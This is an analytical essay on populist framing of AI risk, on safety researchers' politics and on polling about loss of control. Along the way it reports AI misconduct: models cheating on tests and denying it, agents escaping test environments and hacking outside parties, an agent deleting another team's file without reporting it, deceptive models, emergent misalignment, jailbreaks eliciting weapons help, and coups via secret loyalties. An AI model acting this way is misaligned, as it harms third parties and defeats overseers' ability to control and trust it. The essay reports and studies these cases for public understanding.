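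In July 2025 Musk's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on his social network X. It praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk had promised a truth-seeking AI two years earlier, and he presumably did not want it to behave this way.

xAI apologised and explained that the fault lay in code surrounding the model, not in the model itself. For about 16 hours, a software update had supplied Grok with outdated instructions. These told it that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, and that it should reflect the tone of the posts it was answering. According to xAI, this made Grok echo extremist posts when it should have refused to. Musk said Grok had been too compliant and too eager to please.

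A defender of the first premise could argue that, on xAI's account, Grok followed its instructions. But xAI did not want or foresee the behaviour that a few ordinary English sentences produced. The builder's character probably also played some part, because a company with less taste for political incorrectness might never have written those sentences. xAI could turn the behaviour off within a day, so the episode was not a loss of control by the strict definition, but it shows that an AI can behave in ways its builders don't want.

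An experiment published earlier that year found a stranger gap. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it. The examples contained nothing about politics, violence or the future of AI.

The researchers then asked the model questions that had nothing to do with code. On a selected set of eight, its answers were misaligned about 20 percent of the time, while the original GPT-4o's never were. In some answers it said AI should enslave humans, and in others it gave dangerous advice. In a second version of the training, the code had the same flaws, but the users asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. After that training, the model gave almost no misaligned answers.

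The flawed code therefore can't have been the whole cause. One plausible explanation is that the model learned to be the kind of assistant that quietly harms people, which nobody had intended, and carried this over to everything else.

These results are limited because the researchers had selected the eight questions, most of the answers even to those were harmless, and the training data was deliberately bad. A responsible company would not train its model to sabotage customers, but it could do something similar by accident if its automatic graders sometimes give high marks to work that only looks right. When a model exploits such flaws, researchers call it reward hacking. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that models which learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж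 конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

Cheating is common among AI models. When the UK government's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks in 2026, all five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 also began with cheating. InternetUA reports that OpenAI's agents had escaped a controlled test environment and were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

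According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute asked the company's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 attempts, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The testers had deliberately left it connected to the internet, and its usual safeguards against hacking were off.

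Humans had made the incident possible, and most models will never work under such conditions. But nobody had asked the model to involve outsiders, and a trustworthy employee who found the same way out would not have used it. In a letter to Congress about incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders, Anthropic blamed "the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company later backed away from this explanation.

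This doesn't mean that today's models are generally out of control. Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who put the odds of extinction above 10 percent, posts on LessWrong as evhub. His essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), adapted from an internal company document, calls most current models "pretty well aligned", but he is very worried about later ones. These views are consistent because the first premise could be roughly true of a chatbot and false of a superintelligence.

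### Low risk, for the wrong reason

A review from October 2026 bears on this possibility. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. Among other things, it claimed that they were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to have severe misalignment that nobody had noticed.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, checked the case. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk had been low as of July 2026. They thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident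 that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

The reviewers thought the models were safe mostly because they were not yet able to do catastrophic harm. That reason will no longer hold if models become capable enough to do such harm. Someone who believes the first premise would instead expect a model to be safe because its builders wanted a safe one.

Their verdict calls for some caution because the review was relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication. The company didn't remove anything, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. They found that Anthropic could not convincingly rule out misalignment in its models, but they did not find that the models were misaligned.

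The protection that limited capabilities provide may not last. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November after METR had much more access to company data, again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The section it reviewed concerns AI that speeds up AI research, and such systems could help produce more capable successors. Anthropic's list of limitations includes the possibility that capabilities and behaviour "might change suddenly with scale".

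Anthropic is a good test of the argument that AI needs better builders. Its founders left OpenAI and have made safety central to the company's public identity. Many people doubt its sincerity, but even if it is as conscientious as its admirers think, METR's account implies that it still couldn't demonstrate that its models had the goals it intended.

### What a builder's character can change

Defenders of the populist view can fairly reply that *c* depends partly on the builders, who decide how fast to go, how much to spend on safety and whether to stop when something looks wrong.

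In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model had shown more deception and had trouble keeping to the tasks users had authorised.

OpenAI gave up a product launch in a very competitive market, which a company that cared only about money would have been less likely to do. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, is one of the men Bannon compared to the horsemen of the apocalypse. OpenAI's willingness to stop probably reduced the risk, which supports the case for having better people build AI. But OpenAI had to stop because it had built a model that behaved in ways it didn't want. Good intentions helped only because its tests caught the problem, and a model that hid its deception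 better might have passed them.

Other companies have slowed down too. Cotra reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both said they had slowed one kind of training to improve safety after the year's incidents. Such decisions are easier for people who can bear to hear bad news. The blogger tetraspace argues in *Alignment to Evil* that authoritarians are likely to fail at alignment because they can't. If subordinates report that a model isn't aligned and the boss fires them for being gloomy, the model in that case stays misaligned and everyone dies. This is probably the best argument that arrogant builders are dangerous, and it applies as much to a populist boss who thinks God or the voters chose him as to a transhumanist.

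How far good character can reduce *c* depends on how hard alignment is. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic could probably manage it if it mainly requires competence and caring about the future, but that things look "rather grim for everyone" if it requires much more than that.

Even a careful company may feel it has to keep up with its rivals. Mowshowitz describes an exchange in which a critic, Nathan Calvin, gave Dario Amodei a list of signs that Anthropic was racing like everyone else. It included deals for $500 billion of computing power and the end of Anthropic's promise to slow down or stop unilaterally if it couldn't show that the risks were acceptable. Amodei replied by listing costly things Anthropic had done for safety, including delaying Mythos and refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies. His theory is a "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows rivals how to build AI responsibly,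 and he thinks this works far better if the company is at the frontier.

### Cheating rates

Figures published in December 2026 give some idea of how much it matters who builds an AI. The startup Gray Swan tested how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, and its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* classes the results under loss of control. Faisal (2026) explained in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the test covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five attempts at each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

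| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The developer clearly makes some difference. OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven models that cheated least, which is unlikely to be luck. Grok, from the company that was supposed to build a truth-seeking AI, cheated in half its runs. These results could support the argument that developers' priorities affect how their models behave.

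The Google models make it harder to attribute cheating rates to the character of a company's leaders. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated nearly eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon, and the character of Google's leaders can't have changed that much between the two. Flash is from an earlier generation, and Google uses the Flash name for its faster, cheaper models, so better techniques or more effort may explain the gap. Even the two Gemini 4 models, whose tracker entries are dated six days apart, have cheating rates that differ by more than a factor of two.

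Executives' character could still have an indirect effect, because they decide which models get the most attention. But a company that wants honest models also has to know how to make them, and to succeed each time. We can also learn little from the figures about superintelligence. A rate of 0.8 percent is impressive for an agent that organizes files, but a single failure by a superintelligence might be enough to cause a catastrophe. A model might also cheat less when it detects a test.

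### If alignment succeeded

Suppose researchers solved alignment in the narrow sense, so that every AI system did exactly what its controller wanted. In the formula, *c* would be zero and the total risk would be *m*. The populists' question about who commands AI would then be the most important one left.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains why the question of who runs AI might become more urgent. Until now, anyone seizing a country has needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and their refusal has ended many coups. If AI systems could do all of their work, a very small group might be able to seize power without anyone else's cooperation.

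They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state or chief executive could openly replace people with AI systems loyal to him alone. Someone inside a company could build secret loyalties into its models, so that systems a government later bought for its army would obey the insider. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan, hack or design weapons better than everyone else put together.

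All of these depend on obedient machines, so the populists are right to worry about who would give the orders.

Davidson and colleagues recommend training AI systems to refuse to help with coups, having independent auditors look for secret loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the most powerful systems. These measures don't depend on finding the right person to run AI, because they would restrain a president Bannon admires as much as one he detests.

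Two of the three also need alignment research. Training a model to refuse an illegal order, even from its owner, means giving it a goal that holds up under pressure. Auditing a trained model for a secret loyalty means looking for a hidden aim, which is much the same problem as looking for one that got there by accident. So alignment research can reduce *m* as well as *c*, provided it aims at more than obedience to whoever is in charge.

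Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, is less hopeful. He thinks the fundamental danger is the power that superintelligence would give people, whether or not it gets out of control. Superintelligence would make dangerous technologies easier to create, and much alignment work, however well meant, brings those capabilities closer. If he is right, trustworthy builders are not enough, even if their AI obeys them perfectly. They would presumably want to sell it to the public, which includes some people who want to make nerve agents.

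Decent builders would train their AI to refuse such customers, but whether it actually refuses also depends on alignment. Gray Swan also measured how often people could trick models into helping with chemical weapons. GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards failed in 1.4 percent of attempts and Gemini 4 Neon's in 5.7 percent, although OpenAI and Google both wanted their models to refuse every time.

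## Are AI safety researchers cast as part of the same elite?

Even trustworthy builders would need people who know how to align AI, and many of those people come from the circles that populist broadcasters warn about. A critic who blames Silicon Valley transhumanists for the danger of AI can therefore easily blame safety researchers too. Some critics on the right and the left do this explicitly, though War Room has been friendlier to safety researchers than one would expect from its account of the elite.

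### The Extropians

Part of the AI safety movement goes back to the Extropians, a group of libertarian futurists formed in the 1980s. They named themselves after "extropy", their word for the opposite of entropy, the tendency of things to fall apart. On their email list they discussed colonies on Mars, living for hundreds of years and merging with AI. Some wore tags round their necks showing that the company Alcor would freeze their heads after death, in the hope that later technology could revive them. Max More, one of the founders, was still wearing his when he appeared in The Last Invention's *The AI Doomers* (2025), a podcast episode about this history.

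Several people on the list later became important in AI, including Nick Bostrom and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. Eliezer Yudkowsky joined at about 15 and posted in the middle of the night so that his strict Orthodox Jewish parents would not find out. By his early twenties he was running the Singularity Institute, which Peter Thiel later backed, and telling technology companies that nothing mattered more than building AI. He predicted that people would still remember the first AI in 100 million years, when baseball results would mean nothing to anyone.

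Transformer's *Book Review* says that Yudkowsky set out to build artificial general intelligence, realised that it could be very hard to control, and turned to researching how to make it safe. He had stopped believing that the machine would do what people wanted, but that doesn't imply he thought the Extropians were morally wrong to want long lives and clever machines. Yudkowsky's co-author Nate Soares told The Last Invention that he is still a techno-optimist who likes nuclear power and supersonic passenger jets, and that superintelligence is his one big exception.

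A War Room listener who learned all this might reasonably become suspicious. Yudkowsky's history can count in his favour, since he badly wanted superintelligence and gave up the idea when he thought it would kill people. But a sceptic may wonder whether he ever seriously considered that AI might neither save the world, as he first expected, nor end it, as he expects now. His biography can't settle whether anyone could control a superintelligence, because his argument about how engineers train AI would be just as good or bad if someone else had made it.

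The populists have a better complaint about some other people who worried about AI and then founded companies to build it. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders point out that the founders of OpenAI, and later those of Anthropic, feared what companies such as Google and Meta would do with AI. Each group presented its own laboratory as the one that people could trust. Schneier and Sanders argue that market incentives then turned both into ordinary corporate giants that guard their investors' interests.

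People worried about AI safety have twice tried to address the danger by having builders they trusted develop AI, and those attempts produced two of the companies that Bannon wants to stop. This makes it hard to clearly separate the safety movement from the industry. Yudkowsky and Soares want nobody to build superintelligence, while Evan Hubinger, who thinks it may well kill everyone, works on alignment at a company that is trying to build it.

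### Effective altruists and "doomers"

On the right, the harshest attacks on safety researchers come from people who want fewer restrictions on AI. Their usual target is effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose donors have funded much AI safety research. Mathur's *P(doom)* (2026) describes a picture of Trump with his fist raised, captioned "the United States will NEVER be an effective altruist country", which an X account linked to the Department of War posted on 16 September 2026. Bannon and Bernie Sanders had shared a stage at the Pro-Human Assembly the day before, but the post may be unrelated.

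Joe Allen has become a target too. The full headline of The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* accuses "AI doomsayers" of building a fake grassroots movement "to infiltrate the right", meaning Humans First, the campaign group Allen helped to start. According to the article, effective altruists were the real founders and now "operate in the shadows", and recruiting someone as close to Bannon as Allen showed how sophisticated the operation was. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has made much the same charge. He calls Humans First a front through which effective altruists seek censorship and try to turn conservatives against the AI industry.

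Allen made his name by warning about a wealthy, secretive network with strange beliefs about the future, and his opponents now say he belongs to one. He might reply, correctly, that money from effective altruists wouldn't make his warnings false. But anyone War Room dismisses because of their associates could give the same reply.

War Room's hosts have not generally treated Yudkowsky as one of the enemy, although he exactly fits their description of the Silicon Valley elite. Bannon praised his book, and Allen thought people should listen to Yudkowsky's warnings even when Allen feared they distracted from surveillance. The simplest explanation is that Yudkowsky and Bannon want to stop the same companies. That is a sensible basis for an alliance, but the alliance might not last if Yudkowsky began to explain what he would like humanity to do with a superintelligence it could control.

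### The left-wing version

The best-known left-wing account of Silicon Valley's beliefs is a 2024 paper by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres. Gebru and Torres use the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements:

- transhumanism
- Extropianism
- singularitarianism, which looks forward to machines that rapidly outstrip people
- cosmism, which hopes to spread intelligence through the universe
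- rationalism, a community that formed largely around Yudkowsky's writing on how to think clearly
- effective altruism
- longtermism, which gives great moral weight to people who may live in the far future

Gebru and Torres argue that these beliefs drive the race to build artificial general intelligence and descend from the eugenics of the early twentieth century. Jaiswal (2025) writes in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of their paper, that eugenicists first developed transhumanism. Gebru and Torres think the eugenicists' fixation on intelligence survives in the transhumanist movement's enthusiasm for IQ and for building a superior being.

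The label "TESCREAL" places safety researchers in this elite by definition, since rationalism and effective altruism are two of the seven ideologies it covers. Gebru and Torres call the hope of an AI utopia and the fear of an AI apocalypse "two sides of the same coin". They also argue that talk of extinction helps companies, which can describe themselves as AI safety organisations protecting humanity's future while they sell unsafe products and gather power.

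Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* questions whether the label is informative. It covers people who want opposite things. Jaiswal's list of figures associated with these beliefs includes Marc Andreessen, who wants AI to go faster, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has funded research for years into how it might go wrong. But *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page that Gebru's research institute, DAIR, published about the paper, quotes Torres's view that effective altruists and the people who want to accelerate AI have visions of the future that are "more or less identical".

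Andreessen and Yudkowsky perhaps hope for the same future, but they disagree about whether superintelligence would do what people want. Anyone who cares mainly about what the two men hope for will miss that disagreement.

Gebru and Torres do engage with the problem of making AI safe. They think nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything. An engineer can check software that reads chest X-rays because she knows what it is for and can measure how often it is wrong. If a system has no defined purpose, she can't list everything it should and should not do, so she can't tell whether it has passed.

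That argument doesn't depend on the builders' beliefs. A workers' cooperative with good politics would have the same trouble testing a general intelligence, so the argument passes the trusted-builder test. It is not quite an argument about loss of control, because an untested system can hurt people without resisting anyone. But Gebru and Torres want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead of general intelligence, and if everyone did so, there would be no superintelligence to lose control of. On that point their position is close to Yudkowsky's.

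Torres's later work puts more weight on what the builders want. ZNetwork's *Tech Capitalists Don’t Care About Humans* reports that Torres thinks many Silicon Valley leaders would like digital beings to replace biological humans, which Torres calls a preference for human extinction. On that account, humanity could disappear even if the machines stayed under their makers' control. In *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*, Torres (2026) announced plans for an institute to oppose these ideologies and urged Democrats to deal with the "out-of-control AI race", using "out of control", like Bannon, to describe people.

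### A strategy for power

James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, goes further than Gebru and Torres in arguing that fear of superintelligence serves the powerful. His December 2025 essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence* calls the prophecy "less a warning about machines than a strategy for power". He argues that executives who warn of catastrophe make themselves look indispensable and draw attention away from warehouse workers who are already supervised by algorithms. In his view, corporate safety teams provide "moral cover" for going fast, and even the word "alignment" assumes that superhuman AI will exist and that the difficulty is technical rather than political.

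This is a persuasive description of some executives, but it fits the people who want a ban much less well. O'Sullivan says the strategy requires minimal regulation and enormous investment, and Yudkowsky wants neither. People can also exploit a real danger, as arms manufacturers do in wartime.

O'Sullivan called the work of the early theorists brilliant but "utterly disconnected from the actual development of AI systems". That was easier to write in 2025 than it would be now, since the break-in at Hugging Face was a small and clumsy version of what those theorists had in mind. He acknowledged that their work had clarified questions of control, and suggested that developers might have to demonstrate safety before deployment and that international agreements could limit the most dangerous research. Those rules would bind everyone and reduce the risk of losing control, regardless of his opinion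 of the people who discuss that risk.

Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, comes closest to the obedient-weapon version. She describes a "cult of AI" whose members expect to upload their minds and hand the universe to a "worthy successor". She thinks superintelligence is typical Silicon Valley hype, but that its believers are dangerous because they now hold power. She writes that they want "a world that caters to their every whim and desire" without having to persuade or even coerce anyone. She warns of "(br)oligarchic rule", a word very like Bannon's.

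A world like that would need extraordinarily capable machines that always obey. Maréchal doesn't believe machines will become that capable, so she has little reason to ask whether they would obey. Her warning still makes sense if the believers can do enough damage by trying, for instance by wrecking public institutions and wasting trillions of dollars. But if the hype turned out to be true, she would have told her readers to worry only about the cult, and not about whether the machines obey.

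Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist on the left, seems to judge safety researchers by whether they still work for the AI companies. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) wonders whether the companies are building "an extinction machine" or committing fraud, and adds "Maybe both?" He quotes Hubinger's estimate of the odds of extinction. He does not treat the estimate as part of the elite's ideology, but he calls it "a portrait of capitalist nihilism" that people who believe such things keep developing AI. He has more respect for Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".

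Ackerman's remedy is less careful than his diagnosis. When he reposted the column three days later in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) argued that the "oligarchs wielding a weapon of mass destruction" should get nothing for their companies. He suggested that the government could use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets a president direct private industry for national defence. Confiscation would help if the danger is how the oligarchs might use AI, provided the next owner is better, but an AI that would itself cause extinction would be just as dangerous under a public board unless the board switched it off.

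Other socialists have noticed part of the difficulty. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) describes AI as "a weapon of class war from above", designed to cheapen labour, and argues that public ownership "does nothing to change that". This objection applies whoever owns AI, and it makes no reference to loss of control. It resembles Allen's view that good people could construct an abomination, but it is about wages rather than the soul.

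### Miller at the National Conservatism Conference

Some people who worry about losing control of AI have adopted the transhumanist-elite frame themselves. Tegmark complained of "transhumanist craziness" on War Room, and Geoffrey Miller has gone much further. Miller is a psychology professor at the University of New Mexico who worked on neural networks and robots as a young researcher. He is a conservative and puts the chance that superintelligence would doom humanity at well over 50 percent.

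In September 2025 he gave a talk called "Artificial Superintelligence would ruin everything" at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington. He began with loss of control. He said engineers don't understand how their models work, and that reading one model's numbers aloud would take about 130,000 years. He added that they have "no idea" how to align such systems, and that machines people can't "understand, predict, or control" might exterminate everyone.

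He then observed that many people seem oddly unmoved by extinction, and spent most of his time on what would happen if humanity survived. He said superintelligence would ruin education, work, marriage and religion, and compared AI systems to immigrants who would take American jobs and never assimilate. He described the industry's developers as mostly "liberal Bay Area atheists" who hoped to summon a "sand-god" (silicon is made from sand). He wanted a worldwide shutdown and a campaign to treat the people building superintelligence as "betrayers of our species, traitors to our nation, apostates to our faith".

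Miller also made the remark about "feminized transhumanists", but later, from the audience. Just after Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, compared technology founders to the Founding Fathers, Miller took the microphone and told him that the AI industry was "by and large, globalist, secular, liberal, feminized transhumanists". He added that they wanted mass unemployment and saw the human species as a biological "bootloader", though Altman had used that word for an outcome he hoped to avoid.

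Miller later explained his reasons to other safety advocates. He said that Republicans controlled the White House and Congress, most safety advocates leaned left, and the movement was ignoring people who might help. So he tried to start from beliefs his audience already had. About 1,200 people had registered for the conference, including administration staff. He thought the talk had gone well, and he got good questions and requests from conservative media, including one for an interview with Allen.

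There is a good case for this approach. A technical account of gradient descent would probably have lost much of that audience, and some builders do hold the views that Miller attacked. Miller also addressed the problem of control directly, saying that AI could act against everyone and that nobody knew how to prevent it. He passed the trusted-builder test more clearly than most speakers on the populist right, because he wanted a ban covering all countries and told a nationalist audience that "an American-made ASI [artificial superintelligence] would ruin everything we value in America".

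Other parts of the talk work against that message. Miller asked whether AI tutors would teach children the Christian faith and family values or "Bay Area leftist, secular, globalist, transhumanist values". A listener might well conclude that conservatives should build their own tutor, as Glenn Beck did the following month. The question assumes that a company can give a superintelligence whatever values it likes, though Miller had said a few minutes earlier that engineers have no idea how to do this.

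He also included "Rationalists" in a list of people for whom superintelligence will be "the new prophet, savior, and god". The rationalists are Yudkowsky's community, and many of them have spent years arguing that superintelligence would be a catastrophe. Anyone who believed Miller's description would distrust some of the people who most agree with him about superintelligence.

That distrust could do harm, because limiting AI requires people who can tell whether a system is safe. Few people can, and many of them are effective altruists. O'Sullivan notes that the British taskforce that became the AI Security Institute has included members with links to the movement. An audience that has learned to dismiss anything involving effective altruists may also dismiss the institute's finding that leading models cheat.

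Miller's opponents can use the same method against him. If conservatives judge claims about AI by what sort of people make them, Sacks can make as strong a case as Miller can, and conservatives would be choosing between two groups of Californians they distrust.

### "Not a safe AI company"

Safety advocates can attack an AI company by name without any of this. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the 2023 statement on extinction, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers object that Anthropic warns against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers also cited the company's decision in February to drop its commitment to pause unilaterally. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including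 Tegmark, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

This harsh criticism came just as Anthropic was selling shares to the public. But the charges concern what Anthropic does, and they would be equally serious whatever its staff believed about religion or extending human life. Self-improvement is also one of the main ways people might lose control of AI.

Anthropic is also the company that many safety researchers had hoped to trust. Its founders shared their fears, and it employs many of their friends. By signing, safety researchers applied the trusted-builder test to a company close to their own side, which Bannon has not had to do with any AI company.

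The signatures are still limited evidence, because some of the signers were accelerationists, who presumably don't want Anthropic to slow down and may have had other reasons to embarrass it. The wording also has a weakness, since "not a safe AI company" could suggest to a hurried reader that a safe one exists and that the public should buy from it instead.

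## What do audiences take from the story?

Nobody seems to have tested whether hearing about transhumanist elites makes people more or less worried about losing control of AI. The closest experiment suggests that people who read about one AI danger don't usually forget the others. In polls, most Republicans agree that losing control is a serious risk. But neither the experiment nor the polls looked specifically at War Room listeners.

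What broadcasters say is a poor guide to what their listeners believe. Some listeners aren't paying attention. Others already distrusted Silicon Valley and may have tuned in for that reason. Even if a poll shows what Republicans think, it can't show whether Bannon persuaded them.

### Two possible effects

Blaming a villain could displace concern about uncontrolled systems. Someone who hears that an arsonist started a fire has little reason to check the wiring. Similarly, a listener who already has someone to blame for an AI catastrophe may never ask whether the AI would obey that person. Entman noted that what a frame leaves out can also guide an audience.

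A villain could also draw attention to the problem of control, because people who distrust those building AI may start to question what they are building. Most voters give AI little priority, even when they expect the worst from it. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* reports that 27 percent of 3,008 registered voters polled in May and June 2026 thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6 percent put AI among their top two issues. A story about godless billionaires might interest people who would ignore a technical explanation, and some of them might then learn about loss of control.

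Both effects could happen at once, in different listeners, and an average would hide them.

### The nearest experiment

Critics of AI safety often raise a similar worry, that talk of extinction distracts people from harm AI is already doing, such as spreading bias and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, most of them American and the rest British.

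They randomly assigned participants to read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ between groups in topic but not in writing style. Participants then rated how likely AI was to cause various outcomes, or to be capable of causing them.

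The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capacity for catastrophe modestly, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. In the third experiment, Hoes and Gilardi also used a ten-point scale, on which the rise of 0.31 was not statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

Hoes and Gilardi concluded that there was no consistent evidence that the headlines distracted people from immediate harms. In the first experiment, concern about these harms rose by 0.18 points. In the second, participants who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This gave the critics some support, although the result narrowly missed significance after correction. There was no such fall in the third experiment, which was the largest.

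Hoes and Gilardi's experiment is weak evidence that stories about elites don't distract people from loss of control. Extinction and biased software are different harms, and a person can easily worry about both. But the loss-of-control account and the transhumanist-elite frame can offer rival explanations of the same catastrophe, as arson and faulty wiring can for a fire, and accepting one gives people a reason to drop the other. Hoes and Gilardi did not compare headlines that blamed AI's builders with headlines that blamed the machines.

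Their participants also read a few headlines once, whereas a regular War Room listener may hear about "broligarchs" for years. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, notes that the finding concerns individuals and leaves open how such stories affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Bannon talks to people in the White House, so he could change which dangers officials work on without changing many listeners' minds.

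Other large experiments on how to talk about AI are less relevant here. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes three experiments with 7,867 American adults in total, but they tested only messages about bias in AI. The researchers' pilot survey of 250 people is slightly more relevant. Some participants initially described AI as a sentient, autonomous entity, and reading a one-sentence definition of AI as a process for finding patterns in data made people less inclined to think of it that way. A broadcaster who keeps describing AI as a tool of the rich might have a similar effect, though the pilot didn't test that description.

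### Warnings from people conservatives distrust

In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious tested messages about AI risk on separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. It used dial tests, in which people turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about what they hear.

In the first round, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of it. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the second round, the researchers replaced the executives' warnings with the story of how an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. The researchers reported a "sizable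 persuasive effect", and catastrophe no longer seemed implausible to the groups.

The first round suggests another way that blaming the builders could reduce concern about losing control of AI. The builders are among the best-known people warning that AI might escape, and a listener who has come to believe that Altman is a liar may take his warnings for lies or advertising. The conservatives in the first round may have reasoned this way, although they may also have wanted something more solid than a prediction, whoever made it.

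The second round is more encouraging, because conservatives who had dismissed the executives' warnings responded to an account of an AI doing something its makers didn't want. Their distrust of Silicon Valley evidently didn't stop them from taking the idea seriously, and may even have helped, since the company in the story was OpenAI.

These were focus groups, and Engagious published no effect sizes. Between rounds, the researchers also added an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with a claim that it is dehumanising. The difference therefore can't be attributed to the Hugging Face story alone.

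Engagious also found in the first round that participants supported all six proposed policies, including a "kill switch" for AI companies, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A conservative who supports a kill switch may therefore be worried about jobs, children or China instead.

### What are people afraid of?

A widely reported poll shows how hard it is to tell what audiences take from the story. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 30 September 2026, found that 73 percent of American adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, with 38 percent very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned.

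The question didn't specify a cause. People would answer yes if they expected a superintelligence to escape, if they expected terrorists to make a virus with a chatbot, or if they had heard only that transhumanists mean to replace humanity with machines. The 73 percent therefore includes people with different fears, in unknown proportions.

Quinnipiac's pollsters also asked people which concerned them more, "AI being used by humans to do harm to humanity" or autonomous AI agents doing it. Fifty-two percent chose humans and 33 percent chose autonomous agents. Since 73 percent of adults were worried about human survival, at least 40 percent must have been worried about it without naming autonomous agents as their greater concern.

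The 52 percent who chose "humans" may also fear autonomous agents, because the pollsters made respondents pick one even if both terrified them. They may not have been thinking of transhumanists, because "humans" also covers criminals, the Chinese government and ordinary individuals.

People worry about both dangers when a poll doesn't make them choose. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults published by the Future of Life Institute, asked whether various risks were good reasons not to develop superhuman AI. Sixty-six percent said yes for AI becoming impossible to control, and 65 percent for power becoming concentrated in whoever creates it. The figures were 77 and 75 percent among people who knew more about what current AI can do, and 52 and 48 percent among those who knew least.

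All six risks scored between 61 and 66 percent, which suggests that most people have a general feeling about superhuman AI and apply it to every item on the list. If blaming the powerful made people less afraid of AI itself, they might rate one risk high and the other low. The matching percentages don't rule this out, because they could come from two groups with opposite fears, but this is less likely.

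When pollsters ask, most Republicans agree that losing control of AI is a serious risk. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey that asked 1,007 likely voters whether they agreed that the risk is serious and that Congress should make sure somebody addresses it. Eighty-two percent of Republicans and 87 percent of Democrats agreed. Nearly the same share of each party thought companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it, a restriction that would also apply to any companies Republicans like.

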